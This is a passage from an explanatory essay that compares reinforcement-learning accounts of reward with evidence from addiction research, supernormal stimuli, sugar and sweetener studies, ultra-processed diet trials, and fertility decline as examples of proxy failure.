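In a second experiment, one sound signaled water and another signaled the same amount of water plus remifentanil. The rats went to the correct port faster for the drug, but their dopamine neurons again responded similarly to the two sounds. One rat had taken plenty of the drug without becoming keener on the drug's cue. Its neurons responded less than those of the other exposed rats, and more like those of rats that had never had opioids.

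Lehmann and colleagues conclude that opioids increase the response to rewards and cues in general, at least in places where the animal has used the drug. This counts against Redish's account, in which only the drug's cues gain value, and better fits the idea of a multiplier, provided the multiplier applies to all rewards. It is also consistent with the fact that some patients who take dopamine-boosting medicines for movement disorders develop compulsive behaviour unrelated to obtaining the medicine. However, the experiments do not explain why the rats preferred the drug's cue, since the neurons' responses to the two cues did not clearly differ.

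A surge of dopamine is not always enough to teach an animal to seek a drug. Yousefzadeh, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic hub in the nucleus accumbens gates opioid-reward learning*, blocked opioid receptors on one type of cell that releases a different chemical, acetylcholine. Blocking them could prevent animals from learning to associate cues with an opioid even when dopamine in the nucleus accumbens was high.

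### Rats that choose something else

A rat alone in a box with a cocaine lever has little else to do. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty. Each day they tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart, in which choosing one reward meant giving up the other.

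In the main experiment 43 rats chose between the two. They began to prefer saccharin on the second day, and in the end 94% of the animals preferred it. The preference was strong but not absolute, since the rats still chose cocaine about 16% of the time. Lenoir and colleagues then tried to reverse it:

| Change | Rats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine dose raised up to six times | 11 | Still preferred saccharin |
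| Saccharin delayed by up to 18 seconds | 11 | Chose it slightly less, but still preferred it |
| Price of both rewards raised from two presses to eight | 10 | Preferred saccharin more strongly |
| Cocaine available for six hours a day beforehand, for about three weeks | 11 | None preferred cocaine |
| Cocaine freely available for the hour before the choice | 10 | Switched to saccharin when it became available |

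The rats with six hours of daily access to cocaine had more than tripled their intake during that time, which researchers treat as a sign of addiction. Another ten rats also preferred ordinary sugar water to cocaine, so the missing calories did not explain the preference.

Cocaine raises dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and nearby areas far more than sweet water does. If dopamine alone determined value, nearly all the rats should have chosen cocaine over saccharin. A rat that picks saccharin is still exploiting its reward system, but it gives up a drug for a sweet taste without food value. Its choice is therefore evidence about which reward is stronger, not about restraint.

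The most serious objection comes from several experiments in which most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to food, even when they lost a lot of weight. Lenoir and colleagues reply that the food was usually unsweetened, and that in some experiments it took ten times as much effort to get. In one fairer comparison, however, all the monkeys chose the highest dose of cocaine over a sugar pellet. Primates may find cocaine more rewarding than rats do.

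The result also depends on how researchers measure value. When each reward requires more and more lever presses, rats press more for cocaine than for saccharin. Redish thinks repeated pressing relies more on habit, while a choice between two levers makes the rat consider what each one brings. If so, there may be no single number for how much a rat values cocaine.

A minority of rats choose the drug anyway. Serge Ahmed, who led the saccharin research, later reviewed five years of his group's experiments with colleagues and found that fewer than 15% of the rats with the heaviest past use still chose cocaine over sugar when they were hungry. Redish notes that rats that choose cocaine also tend to cross an electrified floor to get it. The minority is about as large as the share of human cocaine users who become dependent, but this might be a coincidence.

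Social contact can also compete with drugs. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues trained rats to press one lever for heroin or methamphetamine and another to open a door to a second rat. Access to the second rat stopped the trained rats from taking the drug. The result held for both sexes, for different drugs and doses, and for rats that scored high on a scale of addiction-like behaviour. According to the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA, 2018), rats consistently chose social contact whether they were new to the drug or had long experience of it.

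The rats preferred company to the drug whether they lived alone or with others, so loneliness does not seem to explain the result. The preference weakened when the researchers delayed the company or added a punishment. People with addictions often face both, because repairing a friendship takes time and may begin with humiliation, while the drug works within minutes.

### Soldiers, surveys and vouchers

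The nearest thing to such an experiment in people happened by accident. In 1971 heroin was cheap, pure and easy to find for American soldiers in Vietnam, and the US government feared that thousands of addicted men were about to come home. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed about 900 soldiers who had left Vietnam that September, roughly half of whom had tested positive for drugs when they left. Almost half of all enlisted men had tried heroin or opium there, and about one in five had become addicted. Only 5% of the addicted men became addicted again within ten months of returning, and 12% did within three years, some of them only briefly.

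Few of these men had received treatment, and about half of those who had been addicted took heroin again at home. In Redish's original model, the value they had learned in Vietnam should have carried over to any heroin they took later, and each new dose should have raised it. Yet most of those who took it again did not return to addiction.

A less extreme reinforcement learner could do the same, because it attaches value to situations, and almost everything about the soldiers' situation had changed. They had left behind the boredom, the danger, and the places and people they associated with heroin. At home the drug cost more, was harder to find and competed with jobs and families. So much changed at once that we cannot say which change mattered most. The soldiers were also unusual because many would never have tried heroin if the army had not sent them to Vietnam.

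Surveys of the general population find that most people recover, though usually more slowly than the soldiers did. In 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues analysed interviews with a large sample of American adults. Half of those who had become dependent on cocaine were no longer dependent about 5 years later. The figures were 6 years for cannabis, 14 for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. The researchers estimated that more than 80% of people dependent on nicotine, and more than 90% of those dependent on each of the other drugs, would recover in their lifetime.

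These figures are probably too optimistic. The interviewers did not reach people who had died, and household surveys tend to miss people who are homeless or in prison. Some people forget or hide past problems, and a person who no longer meets the definition of dependence may relapse later. Clinics have the opposite bias. Patients who recover quickly stop coming, while those with severe addictions and other illnesses return, so addiction can look more permanent to doctors than it is.

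Trials that pay people to abstain give better evidence about cause, because researchers assign the payment at random. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues reported on 40 people in treatment for cocaine dependence. Half of them also received vouchers for each urine sample free of cocaine. The vouchers grew in value with each consecutive clean sample and fell back to the starting amount after a positive one. The voucher group averaged 11.7 continuous weeks off cocaine, compared with 6.0 for the others, and 75% of them completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40%.

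Many later trials have found that payment helps, although the benefit often shrinks after the payments stop. An ordinary reinforcement learner would behave the same way: it would give up the drug while something better was on offer and might go back to it afterwards. The trial also shows how much the alternatives matter. The vouchers were worth far less than the health, money and relationships that many of these patients were losing to cocaine, but a voucher arrived the same day, while the benefits of quitting were distant and uncertain.

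### Disease, choice and reasons

Nora Volkow, a psychiatrist who led the US National Institute on Drug Abuse for more than twenty years, is the best-known defender of the view that addiction is a brain disease. In an influential 2016 article, she and two colleagues argued that repeated drug use changes the brain in three ways: ordinary rewards have less effect, drug cues and stress have more effect, and the regions behind the forehead that support self-control grow weaker. They reserve "addiction" for the most severe cases and accept that only a minority of users reach that stage.

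Brain scans and experiments support parts of this account. Rutgers' *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles* describes a study in which people addicted to cocaine had a weaker prediction-error signal than other people, which would make it harder for them to learn from their choices. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes an experiment in which 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 others learned which actions earned points. When the researchers made some of the outcomes worthless, the people dependent on cocaine kept responding for them more than the others did, much as overtrained rats keep pressing for pellets they no longer want. However, studies of people who already use drugs cannot show whether the drug caused these differences or whether people with these differences were already more likely to become addicted.

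The psychologist Gene Heyman rejects the disease view in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009). He accepts that drugs change the brain but points out that all learning does so. He considers an act voluntary if its consequences can change it. Vouchers, the threat of losing a job or the wish to be a better parent lead people to stop taking drugs, whereas no payment can make a person with Alzheimer's disease remember. He relies heavily on the survey evidence that most people recover without treatment.

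Heyman argues that people become addicted if they keep comparing single days, and recover if they start to compare whole ways of living. Suppose, with invented figures, that a day with a drug is worth 10 and a day without it is worth 8, but each use lowers the value of each of the next ten days by 0.6. On any given day, taking the drug is better by 2. But a person who takes it daily ends up with days worth 10 − 10 × 0.6 = 4, while an abstainer has days worth 8.

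A reinforcement learner can make the same mistake if it is too impatient. For example, one use of a drug might bring a reward of 2 today and losses totaling 6, spread evenly over the next ten days. With a discount rate of γ = 0.9 per day, the later losses count as 3.5, so a learner that keeps track of its recent use will abstain. With γ = 0.7, they count as only 1.4, and it will take the drug every day. A learner that cannot connect its bad days with its earlier drug use will also take it, however patient it is.

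Volkow's and Heyman's views conflict less than their labels suggest. A person's choices can respond to payment and still be harder to control than other people's, and a disease does not have to abolish choice. They disagree about whether the brain changes are large enough to count as a malfunction. Redish separates that question from whether the behaviour does enough harm to call for treatment. He also doubts that addiction comes from a single malfunction. *A unified framework for addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) lists many faults in decision-making that could each lead to addiction, including overvaluing the drug, falling into habits too quickly, discounting the future too steeply and holding false beliefs about what the drug will do. Redish later concluded that addiction is a symptom with several possible causes.

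In her recent book *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, the philosopher Hanna Pickard also doubts that addiction has one explanation, but she looks for the differences in people's reasons for using drugs. Many people with severe addictions have little else in their lives, and a drug may relieve grief, pain or the symptoms of a mental illness. For someone whose friends all use drugs, stopping can mean losing their company. Others have come to think of themselves as addicts and cannot imagine who they would be otherwise, and some want to harm themselves. Some also fail to see, or refuse to admit, what the drug is doing to them. Pickard does not dismiss craving or changes in the brain, but she argues that neither is enough to explain why a particular person keeps using a drug despite such harm.

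Her account is hard to test, because people may invent reasons for what they would have done anyway, but it bears directly on the aim claim. A man who drinks to stop thinking about his dead son is not seeking reward as such, and he might give up drink if he found another way to bear the loss. A theorist can always say that the man places a high value on relief, but this adds nothing to the explanation unless the theorist can predict what will count as relief.

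### A proxy failing inside the brain

John and colleagues treat addiction as proxy failure inside a single brain. A drug raises the reward signal without adding to the person's fitness or wellbeing, so the plans and habits that lead to the drug displace others, much as rat farming displaced rat hunting in Hanoi under the city's rat bounty.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie accepts much of this but thinks it leaves out what sets addiction apart from other goals. The same process that makes someone want heroin also makes them want to learn the piano, and neither goal need add to their fitness. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) argues that addiction differs because the preference is temporary. The person wants the drug when it is near but at other times would rather not take it. If they wanted it steadily, it would be a goal like any other, however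 bad for their descendants. This description fits the woman who begged her family to take away her brain stimulator and then demanded it back well, but it doesn't fit a contented lifelong smoker, even if the habit shortens his life.

Ainslie explains such reversals by the shape of discounting. In experiments, people and animals discount future rewards roughly according to this formula:

present worth = reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

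Suppose k is 1 per day, a drug is worth 5 on Friday, and staying clean brings a benefit worth 10 on Monday. On Friday, the benefit is worth only 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so the person takes the drug. Ten days earlier, the drug was worth 5 ÷ 11 = 0.45 and the benefit 10 ÷ 14 = 0.71, so the same person sincerely intended to stay clean. The standard reinforcement learner cannot reverse its preference in this way, because it multiplies by the same γ for every day of delay. With γ = 0.9, the benefit is worth 7.29 on Friday, so the learner prefers it to the drug then and on every earlier day.

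Redish's simulated user discounted future reward in the way Ainslie describes, because it combined several values of γ, but Redish did not think this caused its addiction. In *Vulnerabilities to addiction must have their impact through the common currency*, Ainslie (2008) replied that each fault on Redish's list must lead to addiction by changing how much discounted reward a person expects. On that view, a false belief about smoking and an oversized dopamine surge lead to addiction in the same way.

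The learning rule explains much of addiction, including how use becomes more frequent, why cues set off urges, and why users respond to prices, alternatives and surroundings. A model-based learner could also plan a robbery to pay for the next dose, which a habit could not do. In their standard forms, though, neither this learner nor one that relies on habit would throw away its drugs because it expects to want them later. People often do this. A learner would have a reason to do it only if it had conflicting preferences and some ability to foresee them.

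## Sweet food and exaggerated stimuli

Addictive drugs act on the reward system chemically, but food and mates have to reach it through sensory cues such as sweetness, colour and size. A cue can occur without what it normally signals, or in a stronger form than is found in nature.

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, described male jewel beetles in Western Australia that tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, golden brown and dimpled, and the bottles were also golden brown, with small bumps near the base. In an experiment recounted in WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), the two biologists placed four bottles on open ground, and two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. One male held on while ants bit his genitals. In Live Science's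 *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalled that ants dragged males off the bottles and left pieces of many beetles on the ground.

Gwynne had never heard of a female animal making such a mistake. He argues that sperm takes few resources to produce, so an occasional error does a male little harm, whereas a female puts much more into reproduction. Before there were bottles, a male that tried to mate with anything large, brown and bumpy would have lost little by it. According to WGBH, the brewers later switched to smooth glass and the beetles lost interest, which would suggest that the bumps mattered.

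### Gulls and their eggs

Biologists call an object a *supernormal stimulus* if it provokes a stronger response than the natural thing does. The beer bottle may not qualify, because no one has reported offering the males a choice between a bottle and a female. The classic examples come from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the end than at the bill.

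Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends made about two hundred fake eggs and tested them on nesting gulls on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the birds cared little about colour or spots. They ignored flat eggs and disliked square ones, but tried hard to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners.

In Tinbergen's original data, herring gull chicks pecked more at a cardboard head with a black patch than at one with a red patch. He later decided that this was because he had shown the red model more often than the others, and adjusted the figures. In *Niko Tinbergen and the red patch on the herring gull's beak*, Carel ten Cate traces how Tinbergen's later accounts drifted further from the data, until they described an experiment he had never carried out. For *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated the experiment and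 found that chicks preferred red when they saw all the models equally often, but lost interest in the red model when they saw it more often, as in Tinbergen's experiment, so that it did not come first. These results confirmed Tinbergen's guess, which his evidence at the time had not supported.

Exaggerating a stimulus does not always strengthen the response. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that when researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallow parents, the males brought food less often.

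Where an animal does prefer the exaggerated version, it may be because selection never acted against that preference. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes fish that live in empty snail shells and chose among printed replicas. The most common pattern was a preference that kept rising up to the most extreme shell offered. Such a preference can evolve if slightly exaggerated shells are better than average ones and extremely exaggerated shells hardly ever occur.

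These experiments show how crude an inherited cue can be, but they provide little evidence about reward. Tinbergen thought that a few features of an object triggered an inborn response, and such a response could make a beetle climb onto a bottle without any reward signal or learning.

Tinbergen also found that some animals test several cues in turn. A wasp that hunts honeybees will hover beside any moving object of about the right size, including a stick on a thread, but seizes only objects that smell of honeybee. When Tinbergen made sticks smell of honeybee, the wasps seized them but did not sting, probably because the sticks felt wrong. A fake therefore has to pass a series of tests, much as food does when an animal eats it.

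### Sugar, sweeteners and the gut

Sweetness is a better test of the comparison with reinforcement learning than beetles or eggs, because animals will learn new behaviour to get it. Artificial sweeteners activate the same receptor on the tongue as sugar but provide almost no energy.

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, gave mice one bottle of glucose solution and one of the sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations the animals found equally attractive. The mice drank from both at similar rates at first, but they began to prefer glucose within a day and drank almost nothing else after two days. Mice that lacked the sweet receptor made the same switch, although they could not taste the sugar.

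Taste initially attracts mice to both glucose and the artificial sweetener acesulfame K, but a signal from the gut teaches them to prefer glucose. Glucose in the intestine excites some of the sensory neurons in the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem. Fewer than 1% of these glucose-sensitive neurons responded to acesulfame K. When researchers silenced the brainstem neurons that respond to sugar in six mice, the mice still preferred either sweet liquid to water, but they never learned to prefer glucose to the sweetener.

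This correction relies on another cue that can be misleading, because the gut responds to particular molecules rather than to the energy in them. Mice also came to prefer a chemical relative of glucose that the body cannot use for energy. Fructose, which does provide energy, did not excite the glucose-sensitive neurons or create a preference. When Tan and colleagues activated the circuit artificially, mice came to prefer something they had not liked before.

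Researchers still dispute the exact route from gut to brain. *Learning of food preferences* (2021) cites several studies in which animals learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose even after their vagus nerve had been cut below the diaphragm. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (2022) reports that the nerve as a whole responds to sweeteners as well as sugars, so the brain may have to distinguish two signals. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (2022) reports a similar gut signal for fat. Nearly all of this evidence comes from rodents, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (2026) warns that such evidence does not establish how children choose food.

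The gut's correction also requires an alternative, and the rats that preferred saccharin to cocaine could not choose sugar instead. People may also choose a sweetener because it lacks energy, as when someone drinks diet cola to lose weight.

Ordinary sugar raises a different problem because it contains the energy that sweetness has always signalled. A person who eats too much of it gets real energy that the body doesn't need, so a theory of food reward has to include the body's need for energy.

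### Reward as relief from a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put the body's needs into the reward function. They assume that each bodily variable, such as glucose level, temperature or water, has a *set point* at which the body works best. *Drive* is the body's distance from its set points:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

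Here H is the present state of the body, h₁ is the level of the first variable and h₁* is its set point. The numbers n and m fix how steeply drive grows with distance. If an outcome such as a meal changes the body by K, its reward is the drop in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If energy is the only variable, with n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of its distance from the set point. In this example, the set point is 10 and a meal adds 4.

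| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 7 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same meal is worth 32 to a very hungry animal and −16 to a full one. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that food that rewards a hungry animal punishes one at or beyond its set point.

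A learner cannot accumulate this kind of reward without limit. An animal that eats enough to go from 4 to 10 gains 36 in total, however many meals it takes, because the drive left after one meal is the starting point for the next. To gain more, it has to become hungry again, and it loses 36 when it falls from 10 back to 4. Starving before a feast leaves the animal worse off overall, because the later reward is discounted. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an animal that loses 36 on this step and gains 36 on the next ends up with −36 + 0.9 × 36 = −3.6.

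The general result follows from adding up the discounted rewards. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, then

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Drive is never negative, so the total can never exceed D₀, and the learner gets closest to that limit by keeping later drives as small as possible. Keramati and Gutkin use this to prove that, for a learner that discounts, collecting the most reward and keeping the body closest to its set points are the same task. Without discounting, the total would depend only on the first and last states, so nearly starving in between would not lower it.

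The theory also helps explain why the rats, once they lacked sodium, pounced on a lever that predicted disgustingly salty water. Under the formula, salt becomes rewarding as soon as the body needs it, regardless of the animal's earlier experience with it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to dopamine responses to salt.

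### When the estimate is wrong

Digestion is slow, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how food will affect the body, and calculates reward from that estimate. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not a key that put the same amount straight into the stomach. A given amount of water satisfied their thirst equally well by either route.

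A false estimate removes the ceiling on reward. Suppose a sweetener tastes like the meal in the table but provides no energy. An animal with an energy level of 4 receives a reward of 32, its energy stays at 4, and the next serving is worth 32 again. The ceiling returns only if the animal learns that the taste is misleading, as the mice apparently did from the gut signal. The sugar experiments also suggest that the estimate does not depend only on taste and smell, since glucose delivered straight to the stomach can make animals prefer a flavour that accompanies it.

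To describe overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a term T for very tasty food:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Suppose each bite adds 1 to energy and the extra term T is 2. The first bite beyond the set point raises drive by 1, so its reward is −1 + 2 = 1. The second raises drive by 3, so its reward is −3 + 2 = −1, and an eater who judges one bite at a time does not take it. The simulated animals in the original study also settled above the set point and did not eat endlessly. T represents evidence that tasty food can stimulate the reward system even when the body needs nothing, but it does not explain why some food has this effect.

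Under the theory, seeking reward and seeking a well-regulated body usually lead to the same behaviour, so it is hard to test the aim claim by watching animals eat. With sweeteners, the two can lead to different behaviour. A hungry person who sought only the reward signal might try to live on saccharin, and nobody does. However, this is weak evidence against the aim claim, because the gut may already have reduced the reward from saccharin.

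### Trials of ultra-processed diets

Modern sweet foods usually contain some energy. People usually worry about *ultra-processed foods*, industrial products such as soft drinks, packaged biscuits and many ready meals, which are often high in both sugar and fat.

In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published the best-known trial of ultra-processed food. According to *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (2025), a reanalysis of its data, twenty adults lived on a hospital ward and ate an ultra-processed diet and an unprocessed one for two weeks each, in random order. Their meals contained twice the energy they were likely to need, and they could eat as much or as little as they liked. The researchers matched the menus for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, but participants ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet.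 They gained about 0.9 kilograms on it, according to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026), and lost weight on the unprocessed diet.

The result is strong evidence that something about the food made people eat more, but the diets differed in many ways besides processing. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (2026) notes that one menu had ravioli where the other had baked cod. A similar trial in Japan found a larger difference, about 800 calories a day, but it included only nine men, and the ultra-processed diet contained less fibre.

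Longer trials have found smaller effects. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025) reports on 55 adults in England who received a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each. Both diets followed government advice on healthy eating. Participants lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (2026) describes a trial by Preston and colleagues in which 43 men living at home ate an unprocessed diet and an ultra-processed diet for three weeks each. Their energy intake did not differ significantly between the diets. They weighed less after the unprocessed diet because they had lost weight on it, not because they had gained weight on the other. This trial is weaker evidence than the one on the ward because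 nobody objectively checked what the men ate.

Part of the effect may come from how fast people eat. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one made up of foods with textures that people eat quickly and the other of foods that they eat slowly. Eating rate affected how much energy people consumed throughout the trial. A homeostatic learner would also overeat soft food, because it could swallow a great deal before its body registered the first mouthfuls. On this account, people overeat because satiety comes too late, and the food need not be unusually rewarding.

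### Milkshakes and dopamine

A popular explanation for overeating is that ultra-processed food causes a large release of dopamine in the brain, as drugs do. Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, with 50 healthy adults, some lean and some with severe obesity. They injected a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for receptors, so less of it binds when dopamine rises. They scanned each person after an overnight fast and again 30 minutes after the person started drinking a 418-calorie vanilla milkshake.

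On average, binding in the striatum was the same in both scans. A person's response also did not depend on how much body fat they had. Stimulant drugs reduce binding by about 10 to 20% in scans of this kind, so the milkshake almost certainly released much less dopamine than those drugs do.

The milkshake may still have released some dopamine. The second scan started too late to catch a brief burst at the first taste, and smaller studies have detected a response, including a pilot by Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*. Darcey and colleagues suspect that earlier positive results in small groups arose by chance. A large dopamine response is also a poor test of whether something is addictive. Nicotine is highly addictive, yet it reduces binding by only about 5%, and some studies have failed to detect its effect.

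People's responses varied considerably. Those whose dopamine appeared to rise found the milkshake more pleasant and wanted more of it. People with larger responses in one part of the striatum later ate more chocolate chip cookies at a buffet. These comparisons were exploratory, and the study excluded people with eating disorders, who might be the most likely to have a drug-like response.

### Why obesity became common

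The usual evolutionary explanation of obesity is *mismatch*. Sweet and fatty food was scarce while human tastes evolved, so it made sense to eat it whenever possible. Now it is cheap and always available. Tan and colleagues report that the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and eats more than 100 today. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid!*, offers a strong version of this explanation, in which companies engineer products to amplify dopamine and so cause uncontrolled dopamine-seeking. The milkshake scans don't support this. A weaker version assumes only that people like energy-rich food and that companies keep making whatever sells.

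Sweetness alone cannot support even the weaker version. American consumption of added sugar peaked around 1999 and then fell, but the share of adults with obesity rose from about 31% to 42% over the next two decades.

Two explanations that don't depend on attractive food fit some of the evidence poorly. One is that people move less than they used to, but in 2012 Herman Pontzer and colleagues found that Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania burned about as much energy a day as Americans and Europeans of the same size, despite being far more active. The other is that refined carbohydrates raise insulin, which drives energy into fat and leaves people hungry. This may contribute, but it does not easily explain the hospital ward result, because the two menus there offered similar amounts of carbohydrate.

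Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer proposed in 2005 that people eat until they have had enough protein. If someone needs 300 calories of protein a day, a diet with 15% protein supplies it in 2,000 calories, but a diet with 12% takes 2,500. This is also a mismatch explanation, since the problem is that modern food contains too little protein. Reward plays a different role in this explanation, because the person overeats while correctly pursuing a bodily need, and making food less tasty would not solve the problem.

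Mismatch also does not easily explain why people with access to the same food differ so much in weight. A well-known version of the theory holds that famines favoured genes for storing fat. The biologist John Speakman objects that genes with such an advantage should have spread to nearly everyone, yet many people stay thin where food is plentiful. He suggests that predators once kept our ancestors from growing too heavy, and that the genes that set the body's upper weight limit have varied at random since that danger faded. On his account, abundant food makes obesity possible, and inherited differences in how the body regulates weight determine who develops it. The success of medicines that reduce appetite is consistent with the importance of regulation, but does not show how the differences arose.

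## Contraception and small families

Couples who use contraception have sex but prevent the offspring that might otherwise follow. Contraception therefore affects fitness directly, whereas overeating lowers it only indirectly, if at all. This makes contraception the most common example offered for the claim that reward signals evolved as stand-ins for fitness.

Sex with contraception comes close to the definition of exploiting a reward source. Sexual contact is a primary reinforcer, presumably because it led to offspring, and contraception prevents the offspring but keeps the reward. But most sex doesn't produce a child even without contraception, since a woman can conceive on only about six days of each menstrual cycle and couples also have sex during pregnancy and after menopause. If sex also became rewarding because it kept parents together, couples who use contraception still get part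 of the benefit for which the reward evolved.

### Adaptations without a goal

An *adaptation* is a trait that spread because it helped an organism's ancestors to reproduce. In 1992 the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection works through births and deaths that have already happened, so it cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to a new situation. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of taste. If taste adjusted to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

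Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, took up the idea in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). He distinguishes the cause of a taste bud, a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and had children, from its consequences, which today may include weight gain and fewer children. He also doubts that modern people do whatever would have spread their genes among hunter-gatherers, because nobody works out what that would have been and many modern activities have no ancestral equivalent.

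People who did pursue fitness would live very differently. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines agents who have sex only to reproduce and eat only because they have concluded that they need food to reproduce. Grandmothers look after their grandchildren, and kill themselves once they become a net drain on resources.

Sperm donation is a more practical test. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so a man who raises two children passes on the equivalent of one full set. A man with 25 children from donated sperm passes on 12.5 sets and only has to make some visits to a clinic. If his goal were fitness, he would pay to donate. Yet sperm banks have to pay donors, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that people compete far harder for promotions and places at elite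 universities than for the chance to donate.

There are exceptions, such as a man who had fathered at least 550 children through sperm donation when a Dutch court ordered him to stop in 2023. Clinics also limit how many families can use one donor and turn away many applicants, so more men are willing to donate than become donors. But very few men try to get around the limits, as the Dutch donor did by using several clinics and finding other recipients online.

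Sperm donation can give a man descendants, but it offers him almost nothing that selection could have made rewarding, since it involves no partner and no baby to hold. People who adopt an unrelated child take on years of work without gaining descendants, yet many of them wait years for the chance to raise one. In both cases people respond to stand-ins for fitness, like the simulated animals that evolved a reward for food but none for producing offspring.

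### A decline older than the pill

The United Nations estimates that the world's fertility fell from about 5 births per woman in 1950 to 2.3 in 2024. Where nearly all children survive, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. Fertility in the most industrialised regions has fallen from roughly 3 or 4 to 2 or fewer since 1950, and South Korea's was 0.72 in 2023.

One evolutionary explanation for small families is *adaptive lag*. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016), which compares several such hypotheses, describes it as the view that modern contraception separated sex from reproduction and that selection never shaped people to choose the best family size. This explanation best matches the idea of reward exploitation.

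Family size began to fall too early for the contraceptive pill to be a good explanation. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* reports that in most European countries the fall from more than five children per mother to fewer than three began in the second half of the nineteenth century. The pill first went on sale in 1960. Before that, many couples limited births by withdrawal or abstinence, giving up some sexual pleasure to have fewer children, which is the opposite of what a learner that exploited sexual reward would do.

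Recent trends do not fit well either. In American surveys, the share of men aged 18 to 24 who reported no sex in the past year rose from about 19% in 2000–2002 to 31% in 2016–2018, and the birth rate fell over the same period. Contraception makes it easier to have sex without having children, but it does not explain why people want so few of them.

Animals with more resources usually have more offspring, which makes small families in wealthy societies harder to explain. Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, suggests that explaining why fertility fell so far while living standards rose so much may be as big a challenge as any for a theory of human fertility. The same problem appears within societies. In 1986, Vining drew evolutionary biologists' attention to it by observing that high-status families in modern societies did not turn their advantages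 into more offspring (Liu and Lummaa 2013).

*Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) reports that women with only primary education had the most children throughout the period, with an average of 2.8 among those born in 1959. Among women with higher education, the average rose from 1.23 for those born in 1923 to 1.75 in a later cohort. Fertility in Estonia as a whole also rose, from 1.5–1.7 children for people born in 1927 to 1.9–2 for those born in the late 1950s, so modern conditions do not always reduce family size.

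### Do small families pay off later?

A small family could still raise fitness in the long run. If parents with two children can give each child more money and education, those children might leave more descendants than the poorer children of a large family. Several theoretical models support this idea, but testing it requires records covering multiple generations.

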